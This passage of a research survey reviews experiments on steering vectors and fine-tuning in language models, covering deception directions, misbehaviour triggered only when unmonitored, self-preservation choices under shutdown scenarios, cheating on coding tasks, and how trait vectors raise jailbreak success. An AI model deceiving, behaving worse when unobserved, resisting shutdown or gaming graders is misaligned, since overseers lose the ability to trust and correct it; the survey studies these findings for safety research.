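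However, Zeng and colleagues didn't test a random vector of the same length, so some of the effect could come from disrupting the model in general. Resistance to steering isn't a reliable sign of danger, because gpt-oss-20b also resisted ordinary personality directions that worked well in Qwen3-8B. The scores come from free-form answers to everyday questions and measure how the model responds under steering, not how it would behave without it.

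The usual pipeline discards answers that fail to show the trait, so refusals need not contaminate a vector. Zhong and Li's "compliant" persona vector overlapped only modestly with the refusal direction in both Qwen (a cosine of −0.28) and Llama. Compliance is nearly the opposite of refusal, so one would expect a large overlap if refusal dominated the contrasts used to build these vectors. Refusals may therefore contaminate a deception vector only modestly, but this evidence is indirect, and nobody has measured the contamination in these models.

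Moskvoretskii and colleagues used stories to get around the problem. They described a character called Alex, who might be malicious in one version and kind in another, and had the model continue the story. They used the same format for every trait, so the dangerous ones needed no special treatment. However, the resulting vector may represent a kind of character more than the model's own conduct.

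### Acted and spontaneous deception

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, tested more directly whether instructed deception is a good substitute for spontaneous deception. Each prompt gave Llama-3.1-70B a scenario, a true fact and a question about the fact. Some prompts told the model to be honest, to make something up or to leave something out. Others only gave it an incentive to deceive. The incentive-only prompts come closer to measuring a disposition because they didn't tell the model to lie, although the scenarios were artificial.

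At layer 35, the directions from the model's acted-out and spontaneous answers had a cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 by chance. The directions clearly overlap, but a cosine of 0.52 means that only 27% of one direction's squared length lies along the other.

The acted-out directions nevertheless controlled spontaneous deception well. Adding the fabrication direction raised the average fabrication score on prompts without instructions from 6 to 85 out of 100. Subtracting the omission direction lowered the average omission score from 50 to 17. In the small set of cases where the model had fabricated without steering, subtracting the acted-out direction made 97% of the answers honest. Even random directions made 35% honest, so spontaneous fabrication seems easy to disrupt.

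Probes transferred less well from acted-out to spontaneous deception. The best probe trained on acted-out deception classified spontaneous deception with 89% accuracy, compared with 98% for a probe trained on spontaneous deception and tested on acted-out deception. A classifier trained to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty in instructed answers recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications. A vector derived from acted-out deception may therefore be good enough to suppress deception but not to detect it.

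*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reviews what deception probes have detected by mistake, including negation, improbable text and style. Role-play makes this problem worse because characters differ in speaking style as well as honesty. A model playing an ignorant character may also say false things without representing them as lies.

*Rift* (2026) provides contrary evidence. A probe trained on role-played lies in one family of models detected lies from a bluffing game in another family. To make the models comparable, the researchers represented each activation by its cosine similarities to the activations for 48 neutral prompts. Deception therefore seems to have some structure that isn't specific to one scenario or model. But the models were lying on request in both settings, and the results were mixed after controlling for answer length.

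### Misbehaviour that depends on being watched

If a model behaves badly only when it is unobserved, a researcher who has seen only its good behaviour can't build a set of bad examples. The Poser test set recreates this problem with models fine-tuned to choose a harmful action in role-play scenarios, but only when a scenario implies that nobody is monitoring them. Poser describes an attempt to build a steering vector from prompts on which the model behaved well, but both adding and subtracting the vector caused harmful choices.

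The post *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* instead used one prompt with good monitoring and adjusted a vector until the model was likely to give a chosen answer. Adding the best vector turned 93% of harmless choices harmful. Subtracting it turned 83% of harmful choices harmless, even though the researchers made it without using any prompts that lacked monitoring.

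This is good evidence that a single direction can control a context-dependent tendency. However, the vectors varied with the example used to make them, and the figures are for the best one. Fine-tuning had also taught this model to switch its behavior unusually cleanly, and a tendency that arose by accident might be less concentrated in a single direction. The test measures choices between two options in fictional scenarios, so it shows control only over a trained pattern of answers.

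Luikham's results also depended on token position. At the last token of the prompt, just before the model answered, a probe predicted spontaneous deception with only 53% accuracy, where 50% is guessing. During the answer, accuracy was 93%. Yet directions taken from the last prompt token worked better for steering than directions taken from the answer. At the last prompt token, the instructed and spontaneous directions were almost orthogonal at layer 35, with cosines of 0.05 for fabrication and 0.01 for omission, although each could steer the model on the other's prompts. Luikham steered at somewhat earlier layers, so the cosines and steering results are not exactly comparable.

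Probing and steering also work best along different directions for simpler properties. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared a range of directions for truthfulness and sentiment while holding the side effect of steering fixed. The best direction for probing differed from the best one for steering in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. A disposition may therefore be hard to detect but easy to change, or the reverse.

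Deception may also occupy narrower regions of activation space than honesty. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) proposes this to explain its finding that deceptive answers flipped more often than honest ones when researchers reworded the question, sampled the answer again or added noise to the activations. Narrower regions would help explain why even random directions often made Luikham's model honest. They would also mean that a single direction describes deception poorly, because it doesn't specify where those regions end.

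### Shutdown and correction

The evidence is least convincing for resistance to oversight. *OPIUM* (2026) derives its vectors for corrigibility and survival instinct from pairs of multiple-choice answers and tests them on another 80 multiple-choice questions per trait, so they are directions for answering questions about shutdown and correction. These vectors can also weaken refusal of harmful requests.

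Free-form answers are only a small improvement. *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) gives an example in which a model is asked whether it would consent to having its goal replaced by an opposing one. The model hedged when steered with an ordinary corrigibility vector and agreed when steered with a vector refined by autoencoder features. Its agreement doesn't show that it would accept the change in practice.

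*Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) extracted a persona vector for self-preservation and applied it to scenarios in which an AI system faces replacement or shutdown and must choose between an ethical action that might end its operation and a harmful one that would protect it. Projections onto the vector separated the two kinds of choice moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.87. Steering with the vector worked well in only one of the three models.

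| Model | Harmful choices at strength −2 | No steering | Strength +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 8.8% | 29.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.6% | 7.5% | 8.1% |

The increases in the two Llama-based models are about the size expected from sampling noise with 1,000 scenarios. Higher strengths made Qwen repeat itself endlessly in over 30% of answers. Lu and colleagues didn't test a random vector or measure other traits, so the Qwen result shows that the direction is usable but not that it is distinct.

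In the same study, 20 models each gave two choices, one to show users and one to keep hidden. GPT-5-Chat made the harmful choice in 0.9% of its public answers and 92.7% of its hidden ones. A version of Qwen3-30B did the opposite, with 25.3% harmful choices in public answers and 1.3% in hidden ones. Asking for a hidden choice practically invites a model to play a two-faced character, so these results may not show how models are disposed to behave when unobserved.

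The smallest-scale test is by Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*. The model chose between KEEP, which leaves a process running, and STOP, which accepts its shutdown. Davaripour took the steering direction from the gradient of the gap between the two answers' scores, averaged over training examples:

$$v \;\propto\; \operatorname{mean}\; \nabla_h\,(z_{\text{KEEP}} - z_{\text{STOP}}).$$

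Moving the activation in the direction opposite to $v$ should favour STOP. A classifier first checked whether the prompt was about shutdown. The procedure then accepted a change only if it switched the answer from KEEP to STOP and left enough probability on the two valid answers.

The steering procedure changed 2 of 84 eligible held-out cases and none of the 192 control cases. The lack of side effects is weak evidence about the direction, because the classifier blocked steering in most of the controls. Both changed cases came from scenarios where the model already chose STOP when the options appeared in the other order, so its original preference for KEEP probably had more to do with the position of the answer than with shutdown.

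### Abilities that cooperation also needs

Entanglement through shared abilities is the hardest kind to test with vectors. A difference-in-means vector subtracts the mean activations of one set of examples from those of another, which cancels whatever the two sets have in common. If a power-seeking character and a helpful one both plan well, the subtraction removes planning from the vector. The power-seeking vector could then look well separated from planning even if the model can't seek power without planning.

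Steering experiments may also miss links between power-seeking and ordinary agentic traits. Zeng and colleagues tested nine such traits, including autonomy, opportunism and goal-orientation, and both models already scored highly on all of them. Even the strongest steering added only 2 to 4 points on average. If the traits are already near their maximum, adding a vector can't reveal much about how they relate to power-seeking. A better test would be to weaken power-seeking and check whether the model still pursues legitimate goals.

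Berg and Lulla found some separation between callousness and an ability it uses, reading other people's emotions. When they steered the model, its self-rated callousness rose from 1.77 to 3.73 out of 5, while its self-rated ability to read emotions fell only from 3.92 to 3.50. But nobody tested whether the model could still tell how people felt.

In the grading experiment, which measured actions, moderate steering in either direction didn't significantly change Qwen3.6-27B's success on coding tasks. The model tried to cheat by looking up the solution in the project's history 6 times in 100 when steered toward a human grader, 11 without steering, and 15 when steered toward an automated grader. It also worked for more turns as cheating increased. Steering therefore changed the tendency to cheat without an obvious loss of ability, but it may also have changed persistence, which is useful in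 an honest agent.

A prompting experiment by Lu and colleagues may be evidence of a stronger link. When they told Qwen3-8B that fulfilling its mission mattered most, harmful self-protective choices rose from 8% to 46%, more than steering achieved. If commitment to a task makes a model resist shutdown, that resistance will be hard to remove from a useful agent. However, they also told the model in the same prompt that shutdown would turn it into a "useless entity", so the effect may have little to do with commitment to the task.

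### No matched comparison

A dedicated literature search found no study that uses matched methods to compare how separable safety-critical and benign traits are. Bas and Novak come closest in coverage, but they didn't measure overlap or effects on other traits.

It is also unclear how much the directions for benign traits overlap with one another. *Persona Non Grata* (2026), a safety evaluation of models with assigned personalities, reports a mean cosine of about 0.09 among trait vectors in Llama-3.1-8B. If that average uses signed values, positive and negative overlaps cancel, and the typical overlap could be much larger. Even a benign-sounding trait can have a direction that bears on safety: in the same model, conscientiousness pointed more strongly against refusal than any other trait tested.

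Zeng and colleagues may already have enough data for a first test of whether evil interferes with other traits unusually often. They steered Qwen3-8B toward every pair of 19 general traits, including evil, sycophancy and the Big Five. In 40 of the 171 pairs, both traits were more than 20 points weaker than when each was steered alone. The model didn't show any of the traits in those 40 pairs strongly by default, so the test would need to compare evil with benign traits that are also weak by default. It would leave out deception, power-seeking and resistance to oversight.

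## How steering one trait changes a model's safety behaviour

Several groups have steered models towards one trait and measured the effect on safety, but nobody has compared dangerous and benign traits with matched methods. A vector that makes answers shorter or friendlier can also make the model more likely to help with a crime.

### Which behaviours move

Siu and colleagues ran the widest survey of these side effects. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B towards answering harmful requests, away from hallucination and away from social bias. For each target, they compared two steering methods that delete a direction from the activations and three that add one. They measured the change on 17 datasets, using the root-mean-square score for untargeted behaviours.

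Whatever the target, steering had the largest effect on social behaviour (flattering users, favouring certain brands, claiming human-like traits and prolonging conversations) and normative judgement (moral dilemmas and political opinions). The most affected area changed by more than 10 points in Llama and by about 5 in the other two models. Reasoning changed by less than 2 points in every case.

Differences between the tests may explain part of this contrast. An AI judge scored free-form answers for the social behaviours, whereas the reasoning questions were multiple-choice. A small model that is close to guessing on expert-level questions also has little accuracy to lose. But the format can't fully explain the contrast, because the moral and political questions also offered fixed choices.

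When the models were steered to answer harmful requests, they consistently became more sycophantic and more likely to prolong conversations. The effect on moral judgement and on agreement with toxic statements ranged from severe in Llama to negligible in Qwen. One steering method made Llama and Qwen less likely to distort an opinion when asked to rephrase it. These results suggest that bad behaviours do not all change together.

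The side effects also depended on the model and the method. Steering against hallucination made Gemma choose left-leaning opinions more often and Llama right-leaning ones. In Llama, two methods aimed at made-up facts had opposite effects on another kind of hallucination, in which the model contradicts a text it was given. It is therefore risky to infer from one vector's effects in one model that two dispositions are entangled.

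Some side effects of steering can be avoided. Siu and colleagues normally rejected any vector that changed the model's output too much on ordinary prompts, and without this filter the side effects often more than doubled. Conditional steering, which applies the vector only to prompts that resemble the target, brought them back down without weakening the effect on harmful requests. It worked badly for bias, probably because prompts about bias look much like ordinary ones. When the researchers used it to reduce hallucination in Llama, the model still became partly jailbroken, more biased and worse at moral judgement.

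The survey has no baseline for the strong claim, because the researchers didn't steer any benign trait.

### Trait vectors and attack success

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), Li, Fastowski and colleagues steered traits with no explicit link to refusal and counted how many harmful requests the model then answered. They tested Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and four Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They derived nine steering vectors from pairs of multiple-choice answers, for traits including corrigibility, survival instinct, sycophancy, self-awareness and openness. The models received 100 harmful requests from a standard test set, both plainly and inside two simple jailbreak prompts.

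Steering raised the attack success rate by as much as 57 points and lowered it by as much as 50. The change was typically under 15 points with plain requests but often exceeded 30 with jailbreak prompts. Testing a steered model only on plain requests would therefore miss most of the increase in attack success.

Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally raised attack success, while steering towards coordination with other AIs or opposition to LGBTQ rights lowered it. Subtracting a vector had roughly the opposite effect to adding it. Vectors that lower attack success don't necessarily make a model better at recognising harm, since the one for opposing LGBTQ rights also sharply increased refusals of harmless requests.

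Li and colleagues explain these differences by overlap with the refusal direction. They summarised each vector's effect on the attack success rate (ASR) as a slope,

$$\text{slope} = \frac{\text{ASR}(+1.5) - \text{ASR}(-1.5)}{3},$$

where the numbers in brackets are steering strengths, and then correlated the slope with the vector's cosine to the refusal direction. With one of the jailbreak prompts, the correlation was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models. The exception was Qwen2.5-3B, at 0.15, but steering changed its attack success by only 1.4 points on average in that test, which left little to predict. With plain requests and with the other jailbreak prompt, the correlation ranged from −0.78 to −0.99 across all six models.

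This result seems to contradict Ong and colleagues, who found that a vector's cosine with the refusal direction didn't predict its effect on refusal. The number of vectors tested may explain part of the disagreement. Ong and colleagues tested about 50 per model. Li and colleagues tested nine, which fell into two groups, one pointing clearly towards refusal and the other clearly away from it. A correlation across two well-separated groups can be very high even if cosine poorly predicts the effects of vectors within each group.

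The slope can also be misleading when steering in either direction makes a model less safe. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, measured how steering Llama-3.1-8B with a power-seeking vector changed the success rate of an automated attack. Adding the vector at strength 1.5 raised attack success by 8.6 points, and subtracting it raised attack success by 18.2. The slope is −3.2, which would wrongly suggest that steering towards power-seeking makes this model safer.

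Li and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more sensitive to overlap with refusal. With one jailbreak prompt, the regression coefficient went from −32 in the smallest Qwen model to −242 in the largest, where a vector whose cosine with refusal is 0.1 higher has a slope about 24 points lower. But with plain requests the coefficient stayed between −20 and −29 and showed no trend with size, so the conclusion seems to hold only for jailbreak attacks.

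### Why removing the refusal direction repairs little

If overlap with the refusal direction causes the damage, removing that overlap should prevent it. Li and colleagues subtracted each steering vector's component along the refusal direction, but the average change in attack success shrank by only 11–25%, depending on the model. In Qwen2.5-14B, with the jailbreak prompt where steering had the largest effect, the change fell from 20.6 points to 17.4.

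The overlap accounts for most of the differences between vectors in most of these tests, but subtracting it removes at most about a quarter of the effect. Both results make sense if the overlap mostly predicts the damage rather than causing it. Li and colleagues suggest two explanations. A vector that points against the standard refusal direction probably also points against other refusal directions, which this subtraction leaves in place. Later layers may also turn what remains of the vector into a signal against refusal. The partial repair is causal evidence for their account, as they say, but only for a small part of the damage.

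### Constrained ablation

Li and Kasneci therefore stopped assuming they knew which direction to remove and used an optimiser to find it. They call this method Constrained Ablation for Safe Steering (CAST).

1. Start with the steering vector $v$ and a random direction $r$ of length one. Remove the part of $v$ that lies along $r$, then rescale the result to the original length:

$$\tilde{v} = v - (r \cdot v)\,r, \qquad v^* = \tilde{v}\,\frac{\|v\|}{\|\tilde{v}\|}.$$

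2. Measure safety on harmful prompts. The unsteered model assigns probability $p_t$ to each token $t$ in a set $R$ of tokens typical of refusals, such as "cannot", and the model steered with $v^*$ assigns it $q_t$. The objective is to make

$$\sum_{t \in R} p_t\,\big(\ln p_t - \ln q_t\big)$$

as small as possible, averaged over the first four tokens of the answer. The value can fall below zero if steering makes refusal tokens more likely, so the objective rewards extra safety as well as repair.

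3. Preserve the intended effect. On prompts that bring out the trait, the model's output probabilities under $v^*$ must stay within a tolerance $\varepsilon_e$ of those under $v$.

4. Prevent false refusals. On harmless prompts that sound dangerous, steering with $v^*$ must not make refusal tokens more likely than they are in the unsteered model.

5. Combine the objective and the two constraints, and adjust $r$ by gradient descent:

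$$\min_{r}\;\max_{\lambda_e,\lambda_f \ge 0}\;\; L_{\text{safety}} + \lambda_e\,(L_{\text{effect}} - \varepsilon_e) + \lambda_f\,L_{\text{false refusal}}.$$

Each of the weights $\lambda_e$ and $\lambda_f$ increases automatically while its constraint is violated and decreases when the constraint is satisfied by a margin.

The procedure doesn't change the model's weights and takes about 90 minutes on one GPU for a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Li and Kasneci applied it to vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness. They tested the results on plain requests and six kinds of attack, three of which they had not used in the optimisation. The table gives attack success rates at steering strength 1, averaged over the three vectors and seven conditions, with the worst single combination in brackets.

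| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% (43.5%) | 9.0% (20.6%) | 1.5% (4.7%) |
| Original vector | 35.0% (63.5%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 12.5% (51.2%) |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% (61.4%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 10.8% (51.4%) |
| CAST | 15.7% (29.5%) | 7.5% (20.3%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

The repair also worked against the attacks not used in the optimisation. For one of these, the original vectors at strength 1.5 raised attack success in Qwen2.5-14B by 47.7 points on average, while the repaired vectors raised it by 1.4. The repaired vectors also kept most of their intended effect. An AI judge scored the change in the target trait at 105% of the original in Qwen2.5-7B, 113% in Llama and 88% in Qwen2.5-14B. False refusals rose by at most about 4 points compared with the original vectors.

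Some damage remains that the averages don't show. At strength 1.5, the repaired corrigibility vector still raised the success of attacks on Llama by 12.5 points in one condition, compared with 47.2 points for the original vector.

Both constraints were necessary. Without them, the optimiser makes the model refuse nearly everything. When Li and Kasneci dropped both for Llama's corrigibility vector, false refusals of harmless requests rose by 50 points and the corrigibility score fell well below that of the unsteered model. Dropping only the limit on false refusals still raised them by 13 points.

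### Matching activations instead of outputs

*OPIUM* repairs its vectors for corrigibility and survival instinct by a related method. It compares activations at a later layer, where CAST compares output probabilities. The researchers first record two sets of target activations, from the model steered with the original vector $v_A$ on ordinary prompts and from the unsteered model on harmful prompts. They then look for a single vector $v$, with the same length as $v_A$, that reproduces both:

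$$L(v) = \big\|z^{v}(x_A) - z^{v_A}(x_A)\big\|^2 + \lambda\,\big\|z^{v}(x_B) - z^{0}(x_B)\big\|^2.$$

Here $z$ is the activation at the last token of the prompt, $x_A$ is an ordinary prompt, $x_B$ is a harmful one, and $z^0$ comes from the unsteered model. The search needs only 32 prompts of each kind.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the original corrigibility vector raised attack success from 28.7% to 45.0%. After the repair, attack success ranged from 26.6% to 34.7%, depending on $\lambda$ and the layer used for comparison. Some settings still left the model less safe than before steering, and the researchers have no principled way to choose the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, every reported setting brought attack success below the unsteered rate of 25.6%.

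The method can also reduce the false refusals that a refusal vector causes, but it weakens the vector's protection against attacks. In Qwen, a refusal vector lowered attack success from 32.5% to 14.1% and full compliance with harmless requests from 56.3% to 38.4%. The repaired vector raised compliance to 61.3%, but attack success rose to 27.5%, which erased most of the safety benefit.

OPIUM is expected to fail when the intended trait should also appear in refusals. Suppose a vector makes a model answer in French. The model should then refuse harmful requests in French, but the unsteered model refuses in English, so the second term of the loss pulls the vector back towards English. The researchers list language steering as an expected limitation but didn't measure it. CAST could have a similar problem, since its refusal tokens are also in English. Repairing a warmth vector could too, if the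 model is meant to refuse warmly.

### Is there a separable harmful component?

Li and Kasneci conclude that steering reduces safety mostly through a removable component of the vector. Their results support a slightly different conclusion, because removing a *learned* direction and rescaling the vector can have effects beyond removing that component.

Write $r = \cos\theta\,\hat{v} + \sin\theta\,u$, where $\hat{v}$ is $v$ scaled to length one, $u$ is any direction at right angles to $v$, and $\theta$ lies between 0° and 180°. Step 1 of CAST then gives

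$$v^* = \|v\|\,\big(\sin\theta\,\hat{v} - \cos\theta\,u\big).$$

The optimiser chooses both $u$ and $\theta$, so $v^*$ can be any vector that has the same length as $v$ and points less than 90° away from it. This means $v^*$ can contain components that $v$ lacked. For example, if $r$ has a cosine of 0.3 with $v$, the repaired vector keeps a cosine of 0.95 with $v$ but gains a new component with 30% of its length.

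This may explain why attack success in Qwen2.5-7B fell to 15.7%, well below the unsteered model's 24.5%. Removing a harmful component should bring the rate back to about the unsteered level, unless the rest of the vector happened to protect the model. The 19.3-point improvement therefore probably comes partly from undoing the harm and partly from added safety. Running the same search from a random starting vector would show how much safety the search can add by itself.

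The formula also means that Li and Kasneci's comparison of removing one, two, four or eight directions is weak evidence about the dimension of the harmful component. They found that removing one gave the best trade-off, and they take this as a sign that a single direction is enough to capture the component. But removing several directions and rescaling, like removing one, produces a vector less than 90° from the original, so it can't reach any vector that removing one direction can't. The differences they found must therefore come from how the search went.

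CAST shows that, for each trait vector tested, another vector has a similar effect on the trait and a much smaller effect on harmful compliance. This is good evidence against functional entanglement between these traits and the loss of refusal. It also fits the proof that many different vectors can have the same effect on a model's output. This may well be enough for a developer, since it doesn't matter much to them whether the optimiser removed something harmful or added something protective.

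However, lowering attack success can weaken the trait steering is meant to produce. For the power-seeking vector in Qwen2.5-14B, the tightest tolerance kept 93% of the intended effect and left attack success 2.7 points below the unsteered rate. The loosest kept 40% of the effect and lowered attack success by a further 1.3 points.

Each vector also needs its own repair. Because the directions that CAST learned for different traits overlap, Li and Kasneci averaged the three from Qwen2.5-7B and removed the average from a sycophancy vector. The original vector raised attack success by 10.6 points, and removing the average reduced that increase to 4.7 points. A repair made specifically for that vector brought attack success 5.5 points below the unsteered rate. Part of the damage is therefore common to different traits, but a developer couldn't rely on removing one shared direction to repair every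 future vector. The original vector also raised the sycophancy score by only 0.05 on a ten-point scale, so a vector can weaken refusal substantially while barely affecting the trait it is meant to change.

Both methods depend on refusal being easy to measure. They need many prompts that the model should refuse, and CAST also needs refusal to be detectable in the first few tokens. A vector that increased oversight evasion would be much harder to repair, because no short list of tokens shows that a model is avoiding oversight.

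### Style and personality

Li and Kasneci also tested a vector for conciseness, which has no obvious connection to safety. The table shows how much each original vector raised attack success in Qwen2.5-7B at strength 1, averaged over the same seven conditions.

| Steered trait | Rise in attack success (points) |
|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 12.3 |
| Sycophancy | 10.6 |
| Self-awareness | 10.3 |
| Power-seeking | 8.9 |
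| Conciseness | 8.0 |
| Preference for immediate reward | 4.2 |

On average, the conciseness vector raised attack success nearly as much as the power-seeking vector, so the effect isn't limited to safety-related vectors. This ranking is tentative because the researchers didn't match the vectors by how strongly each changed its own trait. The effect of the conciseness vector also varied widely by attack, from a 20.9-point fall in attack success to a 26.1-point rise.

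It is surprising that corrigibility ranks first, because one would want a safe model to accept correction. The gap was wider in Llama-3.1-8B, where the corrigibility vector raised attack success by 21.3 points and the power-seeking vector by 1.7. A plausible explanation is that the corrigibility vector partly represents complying with any request, including harmful ones. If so, steering a model to be easier to oversee could also make it easier to misuse.

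Personality traits can have even larger effects, though the evidence is mixed. Feng and colleagues measured changes in Qwen2.5-7B that were all under 5 points, but *Persona Non Grata* reports much larger ones in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers built 25 personalities, mostly from high and low levels of the Big Five, and gave them to models by either describing them in the system prompt or adding the trait vectors. The table gives the average attack success rate.

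| Model | Personality in the prompt | Personality by steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.3% | 61.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31.6% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25.2% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.9% | 3.5% |

The most dangerous personality to steer Llama towards was conscientious and agreeable, with an attack success rate of 81.8%, compared with 3.8% when the prompt described the same personality. An unconscientious personality showed the opposite pattern, with 41.4% when prompted and 29.5% when steered. The prompted and steered models in this comparison expressed their personalities about equally strongly. The results fit the finding that Llama's conscientiousness vector points against refusal. A trait's ordinary meaning is therefore a poor guide to what its vector does, and a safety test of the prompted personality wouldn't reveal the problem.

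Gemma and Qwen3.5 look much safer under steering. The researchers attribute this to more robust safety mechanisms, but the steering may instead have been too weak to affect these models much. They gave every trait vector a length of one and used the same strength in all four models, but some models have far larger activations than others. Li and Kasneci trained their repair at half the usual strength in Qwen2.5-14B for this reason, though they were concerned that the steering would be too strong there. In Gemma-3-27B, attack success was between 9.5% and 11.7% for every steered personality, as one would expect if the vectors were too weak to matter.

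The pattern did recur in one of two reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, attacks succeeded 60.0% of the time when the model was steered towards the conscientious and agreeable personality, compared with 28.8% for a neutral one. In QwQ-32B, attacks succeeded 9.3% of the time on average, and the rate varied little between personalities.

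### Making refusal independent of the assigned trait

Traits in the prompt also affect refusal in newer, smaller models. Cao (2026), in *Making Your LLMs More Objective*, gave three models 15 system prompts, five each for adversarial roles, harmless roles and personality traits. The flip rate, the share of cases in which adding a trait changed whether the model refused a request, was 9–18% for harmful requests and 11–21% for harmless ones. The adversarial roles contributed to these flips, and so did the harmless roles and personality traits.

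Cao then measured how each trait changed the activations for harmful requests. Most traits moved them towards the activations for harmless requests, which suggests that the model represents a request as less harmful when it is playing a role. Four dimensions captured 77–79% of the variation among these shifts. With so few traits, four dimensions would capture about a third even if the shifts were spread evenly, so the shifts are concentrated, but less than the 77–79% figure alone would suggest.

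This result led to a form of training that Cao calls trait-invariant safety tuning. The model without any assigned trait acts as the teacher. The same model with a trait in its prompt learns to match it, but only within the four-dimensional subspace. If the rows of $U$ are the four directions, $h_\theta(x,\tau)$ is the activation for request $x$ with trait $\tau$, and $h_0(x)$ is the teacher's activation, training minimises

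$$\frac{\big\|\,\big(h_\theta(x,\tau) - h_0(x)\big)\,U^{\top}\big\|^2}{\|h_0(x)\|^2}.$$

Cao used harmful and harmless requests in equal numbers, so that the model couldn't succeed by refusing everything.

| Model | Flip rate, harmful requests | Flip rate, harmless requests | Refusal of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.4% → 5.7% | 11.4% → 4.5% | 71.4% → 77.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 9.1% → 4.0% | 21.0% → 7.5% | 93.9% → 97.4% |
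| Gemma-4-E2B | 18.1% → 4.7% | 20.3% → 7.7% | 77.0% → 91.8% |

Refusals of harmless requests changed by no more than 1.5 points, and scores for general ability barely changed. Matching the whole activation was usually slightly less effective than matching only the four-dimensional part. Much of the influence of assigned traits on refusal therefore seems to pass through a small part of the activation space that benign and adversarial traits share. That would make the problem easier to fix than if every trait interfered with refusal in its own way.

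The main results don't show whether the tuned models still play their roles. Cao wants traits to affect a model's style but not its decisions to refuse. The flip rate would fall if training achieved this, but it would also fall if training only weakened the traits. Scoring trait expression before and after tuning would distinguish these two explanations.

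## Why narrow fine-tuning shifts many dispositions together

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow topic can change how it behaves on almost any topic. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, whereas steering affects the model only while someone applies the vector. Betley and colleagues discovered this broad effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

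A control experiment presented much the same code as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. Learning to write insecure code therefore can't explain the effect by itself. The effect seems to depend on what the code implies about whoever wrote it.

Emergent misalignment is probably the best evidence that dangerous dispositions are linked to one another, because training a model on one kind of bad behaviour brings out others that weren't in the training data. There is much less evidence that the same training links them to benign traits.

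### Persona features in GPT-4o

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect with bad advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Training on correct advice about the same subjects had no such effect.

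The researchers then compared the model's activations before and after training, using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, steered the model with each one, and kept the ten that best controlled misalignment. The strongest responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) notes that subtraction almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but not in the one trained on bad legal information.

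One explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during its initial training. Fine-tuning can easily make bad advice more likely by strengthening a malicious or sarcastic character, which also strengthens that character's other habits. On this account, dangerous dispositions are linked in the model because the same people tend to show several of them in human writing.

Dangerous dispositions can move together even when safety training hasn't pushed many of them down at once. A version of GPT-4o without training to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned after fine-tuning as the ordinary version. Safety training may still affect how strongly the dispositions move together. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a different model, o3-mini, the version without safety training became more misaligned than the version with it.

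The dispositions don't all shift in fixed proportions. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but did not increase factual errors, while steering with a satire feature did produce factual errors. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, and models trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice.

OpenAI's follow-up post, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the features whose activity had fallen most. Many relate to explaining things and giving advice. Restoring the one that had weakened most, an "assistant persona" feature, brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model and left the answers coherent.

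The assistant feature is a rare direct link between misalignment and a benign trait. GPT-5 compared steered answers and described those with more of the feature as clear, neutral and practical, and those with less as creative, abstract and whimsical. But many of the features that best repaired the misaligned models did little to make the original model misaligned when the researchers subtracted them, so a developer could probably make a model more whimsical without making it malicious.

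### A subspace that exists before the training

Wang and colleagues found their features by examining models that had already become misaligned. Nadaf instead used persona subspaces from an unmodified Qwen model. These subspaces overlapped across four domains far more than random subspaces would. The model received the same words attributed to a reckless writer and to a careful one, so the subspaces reflect what it represents about the writer.

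Nadaf compared two explanations of emergent misalignment. On the "inference" account, bad training data is evidence about its author, and the model revises a general representation of the author that it uses on every topic. On the "accumulation" account, training happens to change directions that also affect unrelated behaviour, and the broad misalignment is a by-product.

Most of Nadaf's fine-tuned models were only weakly misaligned, so much of the study measures preferences between prepared answers. For each question $q_i$ there is a misaligned answer $a_i^{\text{bad}}$ and an aligned answer $a_i^{\text{good}}$ of similar length, and the margin is

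$$M = \operatorname*{mean}_i\,\big[\log p(a_i^{\text{bad}} \mid q_i) - \log p(a_i^{\text{good}} \mid q_i)\big].$$

A higher margin means the model gives relatively more probability to the misaligned answers. The margin can rise a lot without the model ever writing one, so a change in the margin is weaker evidence than a change in what the model writes.

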